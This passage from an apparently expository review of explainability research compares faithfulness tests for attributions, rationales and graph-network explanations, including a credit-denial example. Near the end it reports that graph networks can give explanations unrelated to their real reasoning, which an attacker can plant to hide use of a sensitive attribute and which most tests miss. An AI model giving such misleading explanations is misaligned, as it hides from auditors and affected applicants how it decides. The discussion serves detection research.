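The problem also occurs with newer models and with written explanations. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail tests to explanations that four language models wrote for multiple-choice questions. On average, the tests disagreed on 48% of the explanations, close to the 50% expected if each result were decided by a coin flip.

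Low correlation between tests shows that they are not interchangeable, so a paper that reports only one might have ranked a different method first with another. It doesn't show that faithfulness is more than one property, because correlation can also be low when one test is broken or both are noisy. High correlation wouldn't show that faithfulness is a single property either, since two erasure tests can share a flaw, such as relying on the model's output for unfamiliar input fragments.

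Shanklin and colleagues argue that checking for agreement is the right remedy when tests are different ways to measure something already specified, such as two approximations of an agreed distribution of altered inputs. The two fillings for deleted pixels may be such a case. Barr and colleagues suggest that the right faithfulness test may depend on the application, as the right measure of accuracy does. If so, two valid tests could correlate poorly, and making them agree would be a mistake.

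## Whether the tests express one concept

Tests of faithfulness can disagree because people mean different things by "faithfulness", because they agree on a requirement but fill in its details differently, or because the tests measure the same thing with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues take these three sources of disagreement from the literature on measurement, and each has its own remedy.

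| Source of disagreement | What people disagree about | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rival concepts, as with fairness and privacy | Which facts about a model an explanation has to match | Argue about the concept |
| Incomplete specification | What exactly an explanation claims, and for which altered inputs | Ask which version suits the use |
| Imperfect indicators | How to measure a quantity they have already agreed on | Check the procedures, for example by seeing whether they converge |

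The three can occur together. Shanklin and colleagues argue that incomplete specification best explains why tests of attribution scores and rationales disagree. They make the fullest case for the view that these tests express one concept.

### One form for eight tests

They begin with a formula, the faithfulness functional, that rewrites existing tests in a common form:

$$\text{Faith}_\Sigma(e;\, x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega;\, s)\big]$$

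Here $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the input and $s$ the model's score for the class it originally predicted. The distribution $\nu$ determines which comparisons $\omega$ the test makes, each between $x$ and an altered input $x'$. The assessment rule $\ell$ turns the model's response into a judgment, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the judgments, usually by averaging them. Together, $\nu$, $\ell$ and $\mathcal{A}$ form the specification $\Sigma$. Higher values mean a more faithful explanation, so the result changes sign for tests in which lower is better.

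The three-token film review, which scores 1.3 in full, shows how this works for the sufficiency test, applied to the rationale "superb", and for the infidelity test with single deletions, applied to the Shapley values 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3.

| | Sufficiency | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | "superb" alone | The text without each token in turn |
| Assessment | Score on the altered text minus score on the full text | Minus the squared error of the predicted drop |
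| Values | 1.0 − 1.3 = −0.3 | −0.25, −0.25 and 0 |
| Combination | Only one value | Average |
| Result | −0.3 | −0.17 |

Sufficiency and infidelity use the explanation at different points in the calculation. In sufficiency, the rationale determines which altered text the model receives, and the same rule is used to assess every rationale. Infidelity uses the same altered texts for every explanation and assesses the attribution scores as predictions.

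Four conditions keep the components separate. The test must choose the altered inputs without using the model. The assessment may use nothing from the model except the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. The combination must depend only on the assessments, and a better assessment must never lower the total. The explanation must affect either the comparisons or the assessment. A rewritten test must also rank every pair of explanations as the original test does.

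Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight tests in this way and sort them into three groups:

| Group | What the explanation is taken to claim | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The scores predict or track changes in the output | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the chosen features changes the output | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, prediction gap on important features |
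| Retained support and invariance | The chosen features support the output, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency, insertion, prediction gap on unimportant features |

Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. The prediction gaps measure the change in probability after disturbing either the top-ranked features or the rest, for example with random noise.

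Tests within a group can still differ. Comprehensiveness and AOPC assess the result in the same way but remove different sets of features. The prediction gap on important features counts changes in either direction. If disturbing a word raises the probability by 0.2, the rise counts in the explanation's favor under this test but against it under comprehensiveness.

### The argument for incomplete specification

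All eight tests evaluate an explanation using the model's scores on original and altered inputs. They differ in how they interpret the explanation, which altered inputs they use and how they combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a general requirement of accuracy leaves these choices open, because only a definite claim can be accurate. The rationale "superb", for example, is indefinite because it could mean that the output depends on "superb", which is false for the three-token review, or that "superb" is enough for the output, which is nearly true. Similarly, people can read attribution scores as predictions of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a way to select the top few tokens.

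This argument works well against the view that the tests are noisy measures of one quantity. The rewritten formulas reproduce the original tests exactly, so the tests would still differ without measurement error. The four-feature example, in which three tests prefer three different explanations, involves no such error. Shanklin and colleagues allow that some choices, such as what to replace a removed feature with, could count as either specification or measurement.

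Their argument against rival concepts is weaker. They point out that every rewritten test measures accuracy against the model's scores, but the functional only works for tests that do so. A test that compared an explanation with a network's internal activations could not have been among the eight.

The form also admits tests that nobody would accept. For example, reversing the sign of comprehensiveness produces a test that meets all four conditions but favors the rationale whose removal lowers the score least. Shanklin and colleagues avoid such cases by starting from published tests and explaining why each one concerns faithfulness, so they decide what counts as faithfulness before they apply the formula. A shared form therefore can't establish that the tests share a concept. The better argument, which doesn't depend on the functional, is that explanations don't state their own claims.

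### Two reasons for a refused loan

If the requirement is incomplete, the setting in which someone uses an explanation should help complete it. Shanklin and colleagues test this on credit denials. A US lender that refuses credit has to tell the applicant the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

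Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Their procedure groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors. It then takes the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, and uses Shapley values to divide it among the factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

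In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a higher score means a higher predicted risk of default. A short credit history and high utilization (using much of one's available credit) raise the score by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency (missed payments) raises it by 3, and recent credit inquiries raise it by 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, so history and utilization get 2 each. Delinquency and inquiries therefore have the largest shares, and a notice with two reasons lists them.

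But correcting either history or utilization alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor would. If the lender had recorded the utilization wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

A comparison of three possible notices shows that listing history and utilization instead isn't clearly better. Higher values are better in every column except the last, where lower is better. The best value in each column is in bold.

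| Reasons listed | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of the drops from correcting each factor alone | Drop from correcting both together | Drop from correcting everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | **5.5** | 5.5 | 5.5 | **4** |
| History, utilization | 4 | **8** | 4 | 5.5 |
| Utilization, delinquency | 5 | 7 | **7** | 6.5 |

The last two columns show comprehensiveness and sufficiency, calculated by replacing the removed factors with the reference profile's values. An applicant who can correct only one factor gains most by correcting history or utilization. An applicant who can correct two gains most by correcting one of these and delinquency, since correcting both history and utilization achieves no more than correcting either alone.

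Shanklin and colleagues find that the setting does determine one choice, the reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, so the comparison should be with someone who barely qualified. One example in the official interpretation uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score, a comparison that also shows refused applicants where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure permits this, but its published illustration uses a more favorable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. The choice of profile can change the reasons given. For example, if people who barely qualify have as many inquiries as the refused applicant, inquiries explain none of the difference.

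The setting doesn't determine how to credit joint effects. Splitting them avoids counting the same 4 points twice, while crediting each factor with its individual effect helps applicants find errors worth correcting. But individual effects fail in the opposite case, when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one then changes nothing, so neither gets any credit, just as leave-one-out gives 0 to both "superb" and "moving".

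The case clearly supports the claim that "be accurate" is too vague to select a test. It gives less support to the hope that context will settle which test to use. The law and its purposes determine the reference profile, but they leave open the choice that determines which reasons this applicant reads. Shanklin and colleagues also leave justifying the assessment rule and the combination to future work.

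### Retraining is outside the functional

The functional holds the model fixed. Shanklin and colleagues explicitly exclude the retraining test ROAR, and the same restriction rules out the accuracy of a FRESH classifier. Their argument therefore doesn't cover the best-known conflict, in which DeepLift did worse than input times gradient on sufficiency but better in FRESH.

The functional assigns a value to one explanation of one input, so adding a second model to the formula would not be enough to include FRESH. A FRESH classifier's success on one review depends on the extracts from all the reviews it was trained on. For example, a comma is a perfect rationale for a negative review if the selector chose commas from the other negative reviews, but useless if it chose them at random. No function of the original model's scores on that one review and its altered copies can capture this dependence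 on the other extracts.

The claim being tested also changes, from what the original model does with certain tokens to what a new model can learn from them. Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as accuracy about a model's behavior on a particular input, and under that definition FRESH accuracy doesn't measure faithfulness to the full-text model. The reversal is better explained by the tests measuring two different properties than by their specifying the same property in two ways.

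### Outputs or internal computation

The functional also depends only on the model's outputs, so no test in it can check whether an explanation matches the model's intermediate steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require this match for explanations in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs internally.

This is a dispute over the concept. Shanklin and colleagues themselves use a similar contrast to illustrate what rival concepts of faithfulness would look like. One requires the internal computation to run through the explanation, and the other requires the score to fall when the explanation is removed. They limit their conclusion to tests of attributions and rationales. They can reasonably say that these tests share a standard, but they haven't shown that everyone who uses the word "faithful" shares it.

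A broader definition could unify the tests by calling an explanation faithful if everything it claims about the model is true. That would cover claims about both outputs and mechanisms. But it would also cover a correct statement of how many layers the model has, so the shared concept would be little more than truth.

The mechanistic concept is also incompletely specified. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a close match but don't specify how close it must be or on what data. They accept that the best explanation depends on what the user wants to do with it. A guarantee about a safety-critical system may require much more precision than everyday monitoring. Concepts of faithfulness can therefore be rivals and also be incompletely specified, since each can be specified in several ways.

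*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from Guide Labs, combines the two concepts in its definition of an inherently interpretable model. The model's attribution scores must predict the effects of interventions, and the variables that receive the scores must be part of the computation that produces the output. The paper calls the second condition nativeness.

People may misunderstand an explanation even when its scores are correct. In one example, the score for an internal variable labeled "sports" correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the variable. But the variable also carries hidden information about gender, so the label misleads the reader about what it represents. Guide Labs treats this as a failure of a separate requirement, semantic faithfulness.

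### Tests that share a template but are not interchangeable

A common form for the tests can also support a more skeptical conclusion. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) studied graph neural networks, which classify structures made of nodes and edges, such as molecules. An explanation in this setting is a part of the graph. They fit seven existing tests into one template. Each test alters either the explanation or the rest of the graph and measures the change in the output, but the tests differ in which alterations they allow and how they measure the change.

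For some networks and graphs, changing the allowed alterations can provably move an explanation's score by the full range of the measure. A bank that certifies an explanation as faithful therefore tells its customers very little unless it discloses which alterations it allowed.

The experiment on this point is less convincing than the proof. On one artificial dataset, explanations from the network LECI scored 81 out of 100 for sufficiency, and those from another network, GSAT, scored 78. Under different alterations, the ranking reversed, with GSAT scoring 84 and LECI 82. These gaps are about as large as the reported variation over five training runs.

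Azzolin and colleagues also show that some of the tests are defective. An explanation that includes many irrelevant edges should score worse on necessity, which measures how much the output changes when someone alters the explanation. But a common test deletes random edges from the explanation at a fixed rate, so adding irrelevant edges doesn't affect the chance of deleting a relevant one. When explanations grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, their score on this test rose slightly, from 18 to 21. With a replacement test that deletes a fixed number of edges, the score fell from 54 to 34. Comprehensiveness has a similar weakness unless the rationales it compares have the same length. Some differences between tests are therefore faults rather than legitimate choices of specification.

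One paper on networks that classify graphs argues that faithfulness isn't always a sensible goal. It calls an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside the explanation affects the output and every change inside it does. For networks that never give different inputs the same internal representation, the paper proves that the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's classification is the entire graph. That explanation would be the same whatever the network had learned, so it would be useless.

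The result applies only to perfect faithfulness in one kind of network. Azzolin and colleagues note that users can get smaller and more informative explanations by accepting a little less faithfulness. This point is a precise version of Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging faithfulness as yes or no. The result also doesn't apply to modular graph networks, in which one part selects a subgraph and another classifies it, much like a select-and-predict model. Strictly faithful explanations of these networks can be informative, at least in principle. The proof is therefore a reason not to maximize faithfulness regardless of how uninformative the explanations become, but it isn't a reason to reject the concept.

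### Starting from the purpose

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) propose in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that researchers first find out what users need to know, then turn this into a formal problem, and only then design methods and test them on data with known answers. They argue that current research mostly works in the opposite order, and that methods such as LIME effectively define the importance they are supposed to measure.

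Their main example is the suppressor variable, which has no statistical relationship with the thing a model predicts but still improves the prediction. A disease might be related to blood pressure and not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model can use age to correct the reading. In the simplest version,

$$X_1 = Y - X_2$$

where $Y$ is what the model should predict and $X_2$ is unrelated to $Y$. The best model adds the two features and recovers $Y$ exactly. If $Y$ is 1 and $X_2$ is 3, then $X_1$ is −2 and the output is 1.

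Setting $X_2$ to 0 while holding $X_1$ fixed changes the output to −2, so $X_2$ counts as important under an erasure test. But if $X_2$ had actually been 0, $X_1$ would have been 1 and the output would still have been 1. So changing $X_2$ to 0 affects the output only if $X_1$ is held fixed.

This part of the example fits the idea of incomplete specification. The two answers use different altered inputs, and the functional could express either one. The second, however, requires knowing how the features influence each other, which few people who explain a trained classifier know.

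Haufe and colleagues object that faithfulness tests reward methods for highlighting features unrelated to the target. For example, a doctor who sees a high score for age could wrongly conclude that older patients are more likely to have the disease. But that conclusion is about patients, and the score can still correctly indicate that the model uses age, which a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know. The example shows that a faithful explanation may not suit a given purpose, not that the explanation is unfaithful.

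Haufe and colleagues accept that there will be several notions of a correct explanation. Their examples include a regulator checking for unfair use of race or sex, a doctor checking for misleading features and a developer removing unused ones. They argue that no single explanation can serve all three purposes. They and Shanklin and colleagues agree that the purpose must be chosen before the test, but neither group can make that choice by calculation. Haufe and colleagues concede that nobody can easily prove that a formal definition captures what people wanted, and they recommend seeking consensus among people from different disciplines. A lender and an applicant, for example, might well formalize "principal reason" differently.

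### The search for one better test

Other researchers respond to disagreement among tests by looking for the most trustworthy one. Chan and colleagues do this with a measure called diagnosticity, which assumes that one of two explanations is already more faithful before anyone chooses a test. That assumption is plausible when the other explanation is a list of random numbers. But when one explanation picks "superb" and the other picks the exclamation mark, neither is more faithful until someone specifies what the rationale is meant to show.

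A related approach uses several tests as imperfect indicators. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) takes this approach to the reasoning that language models write out before an answer, because no definitive test of its faithfulness exists. The paper examines whether gains on one test carry over to others when researchers optimize a model, and recommends reporting results from more than one test.

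Reporting several test results separately is sensible whether or not the tests measure the same thing. Averaging them makes sense mainly if they do, because then some of their errors may cancel out. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are different properties, and their average measures neither. Azzolin and colleagues combine sufficiency and necessity with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either value is low. An explanation with values of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.18, while one with 0.4 on both gets 0.4. This suits users who need both properties, but they also have to justify choosing it.

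The search for better tests is easier to justify when an explanation has nothing to do with the prediction. A later paper by Azzolin and others, *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (2026), finds that modular graph networks can predict as well as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the label. An attacker can plant such explanations to hide the use of a sensitive attribute, but they also arise naturally. Most existing tests can fail to detect them, and the paper introduces one that reliably detects them.

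The older tests are wrong here, as was the one that Tomsett and colleagues found to favor an edge detector. People can agree to reject these explanations whether they want an explanation to match the model's outputs or its internal computation, and they don't first have to decide whether "superb" or the exclamation mark mattered more.
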